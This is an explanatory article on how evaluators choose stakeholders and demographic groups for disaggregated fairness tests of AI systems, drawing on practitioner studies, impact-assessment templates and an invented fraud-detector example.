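# Choosing whom to test for: direct stakeholders and demographic groups in fairness evaluations of AI systems

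## What a disaggregated evaluation is and who counts as a direct stakeholder

A disaggregated evaluation measures and reports an AI system's performance separately for different groups of people, such as men and women or several age bands. It is a common way to check whether a system works worse for some people than for others. Medicine has a similar, older practice, in which the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results to be reported separately by race, gender and age. Before an AI system can be tested this way, someone has to decide which people it affects and how to divide them into groups, and those decisions largely determine what the test can find.

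The case for splitting the results rests on simple arithmetic. In their guide to planning such tests, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, imagine a dataset of 100 data points, 90 from people in group A and 10 from people in group B. The system gets every A case right and every B case wrong. Its overall accuracy is

(0.9 × 100%) + (0.1 × 0%) = 90%,

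which sounds respectable, although nobody in group B has received a correct answer. The gap between the groups is 100 percentage points, the largest there can be. An overall score weights each group by its share of the data, so the smaller the group, the less its failures cost. If B made up one case in a hundred and the system still failed all of them, accuracy would be 99%.

Evaluators have found milder versions of this in commercial products. Barocas and colleagues cite a study of five speech-recognition systems, all of which got far more words wrong for Black speakers than for white speakers. They also cite Gender Shades, a 2018 study of three products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products made more errors on darker-skinned women than on all women or all darker-skinned people. Darker-skinned women are an intersectional group, meaning one defined by two or more factors.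 Averaging results across all women or all people with the same skin tone can hide a system's failures on such a group, just as an overall score does.

Besides performing worse for some groups than others, a system can be unfair by producing output that stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) gives the example of a system that classifies everyone as male or female, which erases other gender identities. Such a system could be equally accurate for both groups it recognises, so finding the harm takes a different kind of test.

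### The decisions and their order

Planning starts most naturally with the use case: who will use the system, for what purpose and where. From this, the evaluator identifies the direct stakeholders, roughly the people who use the system or are directly affected by its use. The evaluator then identifies demographic factors that might matter for those people, such as age or race, and chooses groups within each factor. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a team that chooses age and then picks three groups: under eighteen, eighteen to sixty-five, and over sixty-five. After that, the evaluator chooses a performance measure, and finally a dataset with enough people from each group and a record of each person's group.

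In practice, people go back and forth between steps. Madaio and colleagues ran workshops in which product teams planned an evaluation of their own system. They first asked each team what good performance meant, then had it revisit its list of measures throughout. Starting with measures is convenient because many teams already have one. But a measure chosen before anyone has asked who could get hurt is likely to be the one that suited the product as a whole. The dataset can also force a return to earlier steps. The Gender Shades researchers found that darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one existing collection of face photographs and 4.4% of another. They had to build a new collection from the parliamentary websites of six countries to test the groups they cared about.

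How strict the later steps must be depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. An exploratory evaluation looks for gaps that deserve further study. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance and aims for conclusive evidence for or against it. This is much harder, because the evaluator has to account for everything else that could affect performance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face-recognition products missed more true matches for Asian people than for Black or white people, but the institute noted in its report that the cause might be the time between the two photographs in each pair. Holding such a factor constant helps only partly, because an evaluator who tests only people without glasses will never notice that a system fails mainly on women who wear them. A confirmatory evaluation also needs roughly balanced data and statistics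 that allow for chance. Barocas and colleagues therefore regard most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. A published gap is often good evidence that a group got worse results in the test, but much weaker evidence of the cause.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

The word "stakeholder" comes from management theory. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) traces it to a 1984 work by Freeman on corporate strategy. In its wide sense, it covers anyone who can affect an organisation's pursuit of its purpose or be affected by that pursuit. Nobody can test a system for so many people, so writers on technology separate closer stakeholders from more distant ones, though they do not all draw the line in the same place.

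Value-sensitive design, a method from the mid-1990s for building human values into technology, separates direct from indirect stakeholders. An early statement of the method, *Value Sensitive Design* by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines direct stakeholders as the people and organisations that interact with a computer system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as all others affected by its use. For computerised medical records, doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurance companies are direct stakeholders, and patients are indirect ones. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) keeps the distinction and adds the example of a phone app for bus passengers, which has bus drivers among its indirect stakeholders.

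Designers often ignore indirect stakeholders, according to the earlier text, though the term does not imply that they are unimportant. One of its case studies concerns a large screen that shows office workers a live view of a public plaza. The researchers tested the screen on office workers, but they also surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza, whose images the camera was sending indoors without their knowledge, and interviewed 30 more in depth. More women than men were worried about their privacy.

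Madaio and colleagues define a direct stakeholder as anyone who uses or operates the system, or who could be directly affected by someone else's use of it, "by choice or not". Microsoft's guide covers a similar group. It defines direct stakeholders as people who interact with the system, much as value-sensitive design does, but also includes "decision subjects", the people whom the system evaluates or monitors. In its worked example, hospital staff use predictions of how long patients will stay to allocate beds, and the surgical patients count as direct stakeholders although they never operate the system. A hospital patient can therefore be an indirect stakeholder in one text and a direct one in another, despite having much the same relation to the computer. Ajmani and colleagues instead distinguish "primary" stakeholders, who are clearly and directly affected, from "secondary" ones, who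 have a looser relationship with AI, such as the Hollywood writers who went on strike over the threat to their jobs.

Microsoft tells its teams that the exact category is not necessarily important, since the categories are there to help them think of more people. That reasoning suits a brainstorm better than an evaluation, where a team that asks only about direct stakeholders may never measure how the system performs for anyone else. If a bank's software wrongly blocks someone's payment, the value-sensitive definition counts her as a direct stakeholder only if having a payment refused is a way of interacting with the system's "output". The definition of Madaio and colleagues plainly includes her, so it suits fairness testing better.

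Deciding who counts as a stakeholder still takes judgement, because the effects of a refusal weaken gradually from the person refused to her family and her landlord. *Value Sensitive Design* acknowledges that for some systems every human being might qualify as an indirect stakeholder. Its rule of thumb is to prioritise people the system affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat.

The customer, meaning whoever buys the system, is classified separately. A customer may or may not be a direct stakeholder, and many direct stakeholders are not customers.

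### A fraud detector, decision by decision

One team in the study by Madaio and colleagues made a fraud detector for money-transfer platforms. The product's buyers are easy to tell apart from the people at risk, and in the real team's case the two groups' interests conflicted over which measure to use. The details and figures below are invented to show how the decisions fit together.

Suppose the use case is that the platform runs every transfer through the detector and holds any flagged transfer until an employee reviews it. The customer is the company that runs the platform. The employees who review flagged transfers are direct stakeholders because they operate the system. Senders are also direct stakeholders, including those whose honest transfers the detector flags by mistake. They did not buy the detector and may not know it exists, but their money is held. A person whose account a thief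 empties because the detector missed the fraud also has a strong claim to be a direct stakeholder. The team decides to begin with the wrongly flagged senders.

Next, the team needs a factor. Race and gender are obvious candidates, though their categories are disputed. The team chooses age because it suspects that older customers send money in patterns that are less common in the detector's training data. Few people under eighteen use the platform, so the team compares only two groups, senders up to sixty-five and senders over sixty-five.

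For the measure it has several options:

- The selection rate is the share of a group's cases that the system picks out, here the share of transfers that it flags.
- The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong, in either direction. Accuracy is one minus the error rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate transfers that the detector flags. If FP is the number of legitimate transfers flagged and TN the number let through, the rate is FP / (FP + TN).
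- Recall is the share of fraudulent transfers that the detector catches.

A group gap is the difference between two groups in whichever measure the evaluator has chosen. Here are results for 100,000 transfers, of which one in a hundred is fraudulent:

| | Up to 65 | Over 65 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 720 | 80 | 800 |
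| Legitimate but flagged | 891 | 297 | 1,188 |
| Selection rate | 1.79% | 3.77% | 1.99% |
| Error rate | 1.19% | 3.17% | 1.39% |
| False positive rate | 1.00% | 3.00% | 1.20% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Overall accuracy is 98.6%, which is nearly worthless as a measure of the detector, because one that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about fraud in the opening of bank accounts. A fraud rate of one in a hundred is realistic for that related problem. In the bank data behind *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022), between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications were fraudulent, depending on the month.

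Recall is the same for both age groups, so on this measure older senders are as well protected from fraud as younger ones, but they get false alarms at three times the rate. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) treats the first as protection against fraud and the second as quality of service, and keeps them separate because a detector can treat groups equally on one but not the other. The false positive rate is the measure that matters for the senders, whom the team chose first. The selection rate also differs between the groups, but it counts justified and mistaken flags together. Its advantage is that an evaluator can compute it without knowing which transfers were fraudulent.

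How large the gap looks depends on how it is expressed. It is only 2 percentage points in absolute terms, but in relative terms an honest older sender is three times as likely to have a transfer held back. Kamalaruban and colleagues divide the gap by the larger of the two rates, which here gives 0.02 / 0.03, or about 0.67. They treat anything above 0.05 as significant bias, so the raw gap is below their threshold and the rescaled gap is far above it. In their own tests on two sets of simulated card payments, the false-alarm measures showed significant gaps between men and women only after rescaling. Because the data were artificial and gender was the only factor, the tests are better evidence about the measures than about real cardholders. Any such rate also counts all false alarms equally, although blocking a payment for essential goods does far more damage than blocking one for a luxury.

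The last step is to choose a dataset. Barocas and colleagues describe four ways to get one: reuse an existing dataset, scrape a new one from the web or elsewhere, take records from the setting where the system operates, or collect data directly from people. The platform's own records are the natural choice here because they reflect its actual senders. However, if the platform cancels a flagged transfer without finding out whether it was legitimate, nobody can tell whether the flag was a mistake. Jesus and colleagues describe the same problem with bank account applications, where the true label of a rejected application stays unknown.

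Even with complete records, the gap would be open to interpretation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible predictor will often perform unequally across groups because the groups' data differ. Suppose that transfers are either routine, with a 0.2% chance of fraud, or unusual, with a 20% chance, and that these chances are the same at every age. The detector's risk estimates are exact, and it flags every unusual transfer. If 5% of younger people's transfers are unusual and 10% of older people's are, the false positive rates are about 4% and 8%, so older people have twice the share of their honest transfers held back.

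Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators state what they assume about the causes of a difference and add comparisons that control for them. Here, that means comparing older and younger senders within each kind of transfer. The gap then disappears, so it comes from the different mix of transfers each group makes, but this does not make the extra delays acceptable. Pfohl and colleagues also stress that even an accurate model can do harm, and that fairness depends on what happens to people when someone acts on its predictions.

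## How product teams choose, according to interviews, workshops and surveys

The team in the fraud example started with the people its detector could hurt and a plausible guess about age, but real teams often start with neither. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners. Most interviewees said they needed help working out which subpopulations to consider. In the survey, 62% of those asked about this said such help would be at least "very" useful.

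No standard list of groups fits every product. One technical director said that people start with attributes such as ethnicity and gender, but should choose groups to suit the problem. For software that assesses writing, the groups might be native and non-native speakers. Some teams met to imagine everything that could go wrong, and a few quizzed job candidates on fairness to find people who were good at this. But a team can list only what its members know about. One developer worked on an image captioner that recognised celebrities from some countries and misidentified major stars from others. The developer knew what Beyoncé looked like but could not have identified a missing celebrity from Taiwan, and so would not have known whose photographs to add.

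Teams often learned about fairness problems from the public. One software engineer said, "You'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online." Among survey respondents, 51% called it at least "very" accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after release, despite running user studies. A researcher on a chatbot team explained that each study had room for eight or ten participants, who could not represent everybody however carefully the team recruited. Interviewees said that for security, by contrast, their teams looked for risks in advance.

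Holstein and colleagues found some of their interviewees by looking up products that had already had bad press about bias, which helps explain why many had learned of problems from the press. The survey reached a broader group and is better evidence of how teams learn of problems, although it too spread through personal contacts and online forums. The researchers warn that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated, and the survey respondents probably were too. That makes the survey's more negative answers more believable. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none at all.

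### Ten teams and their planning sessions

Madaio and colleagues watched teams make these choices. They recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies and first interviewed a manager from each team for 30 to 60 minutes. Seven of the teams then completed two 90-minute workshops, in which they named the direct stakeholders most likely to get poor results and, among those stakeholders, the demographic groups most at risk. The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and although the researchers encouraged the teams to continue the work in between, no team discussed the topics again until the second workshop.

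The teams' usual practices gave them little information about whom to test for. They usually dealt with customers and users, not with other people the product affected. Many approached users only for feedback on a system, never to learn who might fare badly with it. Several participants wanted to consult specialists and people with relevant personal experience, such as speakers of less common dialects, but they had no process for doing so and suggested drawing on their colleagues' identities and experiences instead. A manager on a text-prediction team saw the risk of relying on colleagues, saying that the problems the team identified were "very much guided by the perspectives of the people on the team".

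Privacy rules kept teams from collecting demographic details about users, so three teams discussed using data from their own colleagues. An applied scientist objected that this would capture only "people who type like us, talk like us". A team that works this way will tend to test for the groups it already contains, whose problems a colleague might have noticed anyway.

Teams were also short of time. A manager working on text summarisation said their team had to support every region and language at once and ship faster, because "the gas pedal is to the metal".

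These sessions are better evidence of which reasons teams raise than of how often those reasons determine which groups they choose. The teams planned their evaluations under a researcher's guidance, and nobody observed them carrying the evaluations out. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, and three of the teams they interviewed declined the workshops. Six of the seven workshop teams made language products, which helps explain why dialects come up so often below. Teams that build medical devices might discuss different groups.

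### Four ways to rank the candidates

Each team named many more direct stakeholders than one evaluation could cover. When the researchers asked how the teams would rank these stakeholders and the demographic groups among them, participants debated the question more than anything else in the sessions and reached little agreement. They gave four kinds of reason: how severe the harm seemed, how easily the team could get data or fix the problem, how bad the publicity would be, and which customers and markets mattered most to the company.

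Several participants wanted to start with the worst harms. Many teams had no way to ask people how a failure had harmed them, so the teams would have to rely on their own impression of severity. The applied scientist on the text-prediction team proposed multiplying the harm to a group by the group's estimated share of users.

This formula can favour large groups over badly treated ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team scores severity from 1 to 10. A mild problem, scored 1, for a group that makes up 40% of users gets 1 × 0.40 = 0.40. A severe problem, scored 9, for a group that makes up 3% of users gets only 9 × 0.03 = 0.27. The formula also gives a problem lower priority when it drives people away, because they no longer count as users. Suppose the smaller group would make up 6% of users if the product worked for it, but half its members have given up. At 6%, its problem would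 have scored 9 × 0.06 = 0.54 and come first.

A member of the meeting-summarisation team asked how to weigh a severe problem for a few users against a milder one for many. Another participant wanted to count the cumulative harm to a group from many small slights, which scoring each failure separately would miss.

Convenience was another criterion. A manager on a team whose software identifies skills in CVs gave top priority to people who dictate their CVs, because the team was already working with an accessibility group. These people may well have needed the attention. For the text-prediction team, the convenient choice was speakers of British English, whose predictions it could improve quickly. Madaio and colleagues doubt that these speakers get especially bad results, and AI systems do not usually marginalise them. Three of the seven teams discussed ranking groups by how easily they could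 fix the system for each one. Ranking by available data similarly favours the people who already use a product most, because a company tends to hold the most data about them.

The text-prediction team also considered publicity. One member asked whether poor service for British English speakers would have a high, medium or low impact on the company's public image, then ranked speakers of African American language higher because of both the harm and the chance that a story would go viral. A developer on the chatbot team hoped to catch offensive replies before a user posted them online, and others imagined the newspaper headlines that might follow.

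In the text-prediction team, fear of bad press favoured a group that language technology often serves badly, as the speech-recognition results in the previous section suggest. But this fear can only help groups whose complaints get public attention. People who rarely use social media, or who complain in a language that few journalists read, remain a low priority however badly the product serves them. Fear of bad press also keeps teams focused on old scandals, such as a well-known case of bias in an Amazon CV-screening system, which one participant cited.

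Customers' needs shaped the choice of measure as well as the choice of people. In the real fraud-detection team, the fraud specialists wanted the strictest possible model, while the business side did not want it to flag almost every client. The disagreement "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team eventually got both sides to meet, but nobody there represented the people whose transactions might be wrongly flagged. The technical manager said that the customer defines the best metric, and the customer was the company running the money-transfer platform. Fewer flags may also have suited honest senders, but only on average. In the invented figures given earlier, a company could be satisfied with an overall false positive rate of 1.2% while older senders faced 3%.

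Customers also determined which markets a team looked at first. Participants on almost every team said that their company sorted markets into tiers and released products in that order. The text-prediction product began with English in the United States and Canada, then moved through three tiers of languages, chosen mostly for business opportunity. If testing follows the same order, teams find out last whether the product works for people in the lower tiers. One manager worried about the late release itself, because if the tool makes people more productive, speakers of a third-tier language who get it two years late will fall further behind.

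Participants said that launches followed the market and did not appear to depend on any evaluation. In principle, launching in tiers could help fairness work, since a team could study one region properly and apply the lessons in the next.

### The case for the teams' priorities

Madaio and colleagues argue that all four criteria can deepen existing inequalities, and the examples support this. But a team that cannot afford to test for everyone has to rank groups somehow, and severity and reach are reasonable criteria. A participant on the chatbot team suggested that if the team could do a lot of good for one group and a little for another, it should start with the group it could help most. Completely ignoring the number of people affected would be hard to justify to the many who would then wait.

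The objection is stronger against how teams estimate severity and reach. They guess at severity and estimate reach from their current users. A team could instead count everyone the product affects or is meant to serve, and decide in advance to test for any group that faces severe harm, whatever its size. It could make both changes and still use ranking.

Teams also have some reason to choose groups whose problems are easy to fix. A quick fix for British English helps real people and takes little away from others, as long as the easy cases don't use up the whole budget. Publicity is a crude guide to harm, but managers respond to it. The commercial criterion is hardest to defend when the customer and the affected person are different people. A money-transfer company pays for a fraud detector based on its value to the company, and that price may not reflect the harm a mistake does to a sender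 who never chose the product. The conflict is milder when customers are themselves the direct stakeholders, such as people who buy a dictation program for personal use, but the criterion can still leave out people who never became customers because the product didn't work well enough for them.

### A list from above and money to use it

Some participants would have preferred not to draw up their own lists. The applied scientist on the text-prediction team wanted linguists and researchers to create "a company-wide list" of demographic factors and the groups within each. Each team would then decide which entries mattered most for its product, but a team that had not considered a listed group would be "missing a requirement". A colleague complained that without such help they were all working this out from scratch.

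The proposed central list would at least stop each team from relying entirely on what its members happened to think of. Madaio and colleagues suspect that some participants also wanted to hand off the responsibility for choosing. They doubt that one list could suit many products and countries, and the point about native speakers and writing software from the earlier interviews supports this doubt. They also expect that a company that ranks its markets by value would produce a list that favors the more valuable ones. A central list seems safer as a minimum that teams must add to than as a complete answer. Impact-assessment templates are a related attempt to give teams a common starting point.

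Even a team with a perfect list of groups to test for would need money to do the testing. One manager said the team had no budget for gathering more data or labelling what it had. Another, whose team declined the workshops, explained that fairness testing is hard to prioritise for someone whose goal is to increase market share. Several teams said their leaders wanted evidence that the product was harming some group before they would pay for an evaluation, but the teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence.

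Holstein and colleagues had earlier found a version of this problem. A manager responsible for a translation system wanted a hundred examples of the same failure, because they would make it much easier to get colleagues to accept the problem and solve it. In their survey, 62% of those asked said a tool for finding more instances of a known failure would be at least "very" useful. In the later workshops, the manager on the CV team wanted to show leadership a success story in which another team had measured a gap, collected a little more data and closed the gap.

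A small exploratory test on data the team already holds might produce enough evidence to secure a budget. But it would also bring back the bias towards groups whose data are easy to get. A group missing from the company's records could remain untested even after the first test succeeded.

### Whom companies involve

The workshops show commercial pressure inside a few teams. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) looked more widely, comparing official advice with commercial practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including United Nations bodies, governments and campaigning groups such as Amnesty International. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one specific system that the respondent had worked on.

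The documents present involvement largely as a way to give affected people more say. Twenty-six of the 29 organisations recommended it for shifting decision-making power, and the same number for understanding the setting in which a system will operate. Among practitioners, by contrast, the most common reason was to understand stakeholders' needs, which 58% selected, while 41% wanted a better fit with customers' expectations. Only 11% selected giving agency to the people the system affects. Kallina and colleagues count understanding needs as a commercial motive, which is a little harsh, since a team can want to understand people for their own sake. Their interviews support calling it commercial better than the survey does, because several interviewees said outright that the aim was a product that would sell.

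The survey's most striking result is the distance between the people respondents expected to affect and the people they involved. Of all respondents, 28% said their system affected the general public and 4% had involved it. For affected people who do not use the system, the figures were 32% and 11%. These are shares of everyone surveyed, so they do not show how many of the respondents who expected an effect went on to involve the people concerned. Working back from the percentages that Kallina and colleagues report gives these counts:

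| | Expected an effect on this group | Involved the group, all respondents | Involved it, among those who expected an effect | Involved it, among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End users | 97 of 130 | 75 of 130 (58%) | 60 of 97 (62%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Affected non-users | 42 of 130 | 14 of 130 (11%) | 6 of 42 (14%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |
| General public | 37 of 130 | 5 of 130 (4%) | 3 of 37 (8%) | 2 of 93 (2%) |

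Of the 42 respondents who thought their system affected non-users, 36 had not involved any. Kallina and colleagues tested whether respondents were more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it. They found no significant difference for any group and concluded that involvement was independent of expected effect. The survey is too small to support that conclusion. Involvement was higher for every group when respondents expected an effect, and because only five respondents had involved the public, the test could have detected only a very large difference. The survey is good evidence that companies seldom involve these groups, but weak evidence that they pay no attention to who is affected.

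When companies did bring in outsiders, they tended to do so late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which normally happen after the company has settled what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective together with its intended users or with affected non-users. When asked who decides which stakeholders to involve, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% senior executives, 35% the legal department, and only 14% someone responsible for ethics. One interviewee who had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group said management cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

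Teams in regulated industries seem to involve a somewhat wider range of people. In these industries, 17% of respondents had brought in an outside party to assess risks, compared with 2% elsewhere. For affected non-users, the figures were 17% and 5%, but that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Regulated companies may also differ in other ways, such as size, so the comparison cannot show that regulation caused the wider involvement.

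The sample calls for some caution. Ninety-nine of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the study relied on related skills and screening questions. About three-quarters of respondents had three years' experience or less, 82% were men and 84% lived in Europe. The recruitment material also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who cared about it and made companies look better than they are. More importantly for fairness testing, the survey covered which people companies involve, not which groups they test for. Involvement affects the choice of groups, but a bank can measure its false positive rate for older customers without speaking to any of them, or interview dozens of them without calculating the rate.

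### Whether practice has changed

Most of this evidence comes from people who had some reason to care about fairness. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) avoided this problem by leaving fairness out of its recruitment messages. It reports interviews, averaging 45 minutes each, with 26 people who had practical AI experience and whose projects spanned 23 countries.

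Some participants knew very little about the subject. One said they had not heard of fairness in this sense before. Another thought that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, a standard the system in the opening example would meet even though it fails for everyone in group B. The interviewers explained the term to people who needed it, so some of the later answers reflect that explanation as well as the participants' own practice.

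For many of these teams, the question of which groups to compare never arose. When they had to trade fairness against performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 left fairness out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable, and four called it a core value. One data science manager said fairness would lose priority unless someone had explicitly made it a product requirement. An engineer whose team consulted the client about deadlines said the team did not measure fairness and that performance was the big concern. Only two or three participants (the paper gives both counts) used measures that compare groups or similar individuals. Most of the rest used overall scores such as accuracy, which require no choice of group, or measured nothing relevant.

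When participants did think about groups, they were often limited by the data they had. One engineer in Ecuador found that a dataset from the United States did not match Ecuador's Black population, and that the model kept making mistakes on Black people. Results from one country were a poor guide to the other, even though the label "Black" would have been the same in both. A data scientist had so few examples of customers with very high incomes that the team treated them as outliers. Those customers may need little protection, but a team that drops a small group from its data as outliers cannot test how the system treats that group.

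The study covered 26 people in 23 countries, some of whom worked mainly in research, so it cannot support comparisons between countries or precise rates for the industry. Comparing its 16 in 26 with the 36% in the earlier survey who said their team gave fairness no priority would not show a trend either, because the two studies used different questions and recruitment methods. A group chosen without regard to its interest in fairness would probably show less interest even if nothing had changed.

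None of these studies returned to the same teams years later, so they do not show whether companies now choose groups better than they did in 2018. Participants in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) still described feeling exhausted and discouraged when their organisations repeatedly put off their concerns about fairness or dismissed them as impractical. People who had met this resistance may have been especially willing to take part, so the study cannot show how common it is. But it suggests that teams' difficulty in choosing groups is only partly a lack of knowledge, since some of these professionals had already identified a problem and could not get anyone to act on it.

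## Templates and brainstorming tools for listing affected people

Teams can choose from many published procedures for listing the people their system could affect. According to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), there were 38 distinct methods of AI impact assessment by 2021. In an impact assessment, a team writes down whom its system could help or harm and what it plans to do about the harms. Other procedures map the people around a product, and several newer tools use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to suggest people the team has forgotten. These procedures can produce more ideas, but it is much harder to show that they lead teams to test better-chosen groups.

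### Filling in Microsoft's template

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a form that a product team completes before development and updates at least once a year. Microsoft still offers it to other organisations on its *Tools and practices* web page.

The team first brainstorms every use it can think of for the system, however outlandish, and sorts them into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuses. For each intended use, it fills in a table with room for ten stakeholders and the possible benefits and harms to each. It then answers fairness questions under three goals. Quality of service covers systems that might work worse for some groups in ways that a different design could fix. Allocation covers systems that directly affect who gets jobs, housing, healthcare and similar opportunities. The third goal covers output that stereotypes, demeans or erases people.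 For each goal that applies, the team names the affected stakeholders, chooses which demographic groups to prioritise among them, and explains how the system might affect each group.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a company sells a program that reads CVs, scores each applicant against a job description and shows a recruiter the fifty highest scorers. The employer is the customer, and recruiters and applicants are both direct stakeholders. The team's quality-of-service table might look like this:

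| Stakeholders | Groups the team prioritises | How the program might affect them |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | People who trained abroad | It may not recognise their qualifications, and so score them below equally qualified local applicants. |
| Applicants | People with long career breaks, many of them women who were raising children | It may treat a gap in dates as a lack of experience. |
| Applicants | Disabled people who dictate their CVs | Dictation errors may hide a skill that the program looks for. |
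| Applicants | People over fifty | It may cut off long CVs or miss older names for current skills. |
| Recruiters | Recruiters who use screen readers | They may be unable to read the explanation of a score, and so miss its mistakes. |

The last column makes the table more useful than a plain list, because the team can use a suspected mechanism to decide what to measure. For people who trained abroad, the team could collect CVs that experienced recruiters judged suitable, then compare how often the program leaves out those with foreign qualifications and those with domestic ones. Thinking about mechanisms may also show the team that it needs to divide a group. For example, the program may not distinguish a career break for childcare from one spent in prison, but the two groups of applicants have little else in common.

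The allocation goal applies too, because the program affects who gets a job. The same groups could appear in that table for different reasons. For example, a program that read every CV perfectly could still favour applicants who resemble the employer's past recruits.

The form has no column for evidence, for the severity of a harm or for groups that the team considered and dropped. A reviewer who sees five rows can't tell whether the team chose them after a long discussion or wrote down the first five that came to mind. The fairness tables also cover only intended uses. In the hospital example in Microsoft's guide, an insurer refuses to pay for stays longer than the system predicted. The example's team classes this as an unsupported use, so the patients who lose their cover would get no row in the fairness tables unless they were listed for another reason.

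A team can choose suitable groups for a template entry but leave out the ways the system might serve them worse. Callaghan Innovation's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* covers a 2024 pilot of a chatbot that answers questions about New Zealand's public services. Under quality of service, the team prioritised people who don't speak English and people with learning disabilities. Both choices suit a product meant to replace searching through jargon-heavy English websites. But the explanation is mostly about how the chatbot would help these people, and the released version still has the placeholder "INSERT" where the supported languages should be. The team wrote that, where possible, these users would get the same quality of service because it had considered them in the design. Elsewhere in the form, it acknowledged that the chatbot performs worse in languages with fewer speakers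 or less data, but it left this likely gap out of the table meant for differences between groups.

### Ranking people by effect or by influence

Before choosing groups, a team can map its stakeholders, and the map depends heavily on the theory behind it. Value-sensitive design, for example, ranks people mainly by how strongly the technology affects them.

A 1997 model from management theory by Mitchell, Agle and Wood ranks stakeholders by how many of three attributes managers see in them. Power is the ability to make an organisation do something it would not otherwise do. Legitimacy means people regard the stakeholder's claim as proper. Urgency means the claim matters greatly to the stakeholder and can't wait. Stakeholders with all three get managers' attention first.

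The two approaches can put the people around the CV program in opposite orders:

| | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Rank by attributes | Rank by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer about to renew its contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Recruiters, who can ignore the scores | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Suitable applicants whom the program leaves out | No | Yes | No | 3 | 1 |

The applicants urgently need work, but they don't know that a program misread their CVs, so they make no urgent claim to the managers. If one of them finds out and sues, she gains power and urgency and ranks equally with the employer, although the program has done her no further harm.

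Mitchell and his co-authors' model describes whom managers notice, and it fits the teams in the previous section that ranked groups by publicity and by market. It would be a poor rule for choosing whom to test, but a fairness team could use it to look for people it might otherwise overlook, who have a legitimate claim but neither power nor urgency.

Both maps also list "applicants" as a single entry. The team can use the maps to move that entry up or down the list, but still has to decide whether to compare applicants by age, disability or place of training.

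### Adapting a checklist

Fairness checklists usually name some demographic factors, but in general terms. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how practitioners would adapt one such checklist to their own products. The checklist, which the researchers had developed earlier with practitioners, starts with a team envisioning its system's stakeholders, from the people who decide whether to adopt the system to society as a whole. It suggests dividing them by race, gender, age, disability status, skin tone and combinations of these.

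The 13 participants came from seven organisations. In interviews of about an hour, they adapted the checklist to their work and sketched how their teams would use it. Only three had used the checklist before, so most were describing what they would do.

Participants found that adapting it took work. A data science manager in healthcare described adding concerns specific to that field, sometimes during a half-day meeting at the start of a project. An adviser on fairness policy liked a question about whom the system would give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Most participants thought project or product managers should adapt it, with help from colleagues. Far fewer mentioned bringing in outside experts, though one healthcare engineer wanted to include clinicians, nurses and the person who does the billing, whom a team of engineers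 might easily leave out.

Several participants thought the checklist's main benefit was the conversation it prompted, which could make colleagues more aware of fairness and give them a shared vocabulary. That seems plausible, but Madaio and colleagues did not compare the groups that teams chose with and without the checklist. Participants were also unsure who had the authority to decide that a team had completed an item, so even a team that adapted the list carefully might have nobody to object if it skipped a group.

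### Lists written by language models

AHA! and Farsight are two early tools that use language models to help identify who an AI system might harm and how. With AHA!, a team describes how it plans to use an AI system, and the tool generates examples of harm to different stakeholders. While a developer is still writing the instructions for an AI application, Farsight finds news reports of past incidents that resemble the text, then generates possible uses, stakeholders and harms for the developer to explore and edit.

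Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) add human judges in *ECHO*, which they tried on medical diagnosis and hiring. They gave GPT-4 a list of stakeholders in a loan application as an example and had it produce similar lists for both fields. GPT-4 suggested many roles, which the researchers cut to four per field. For hiring, they kept applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, developers and the company.

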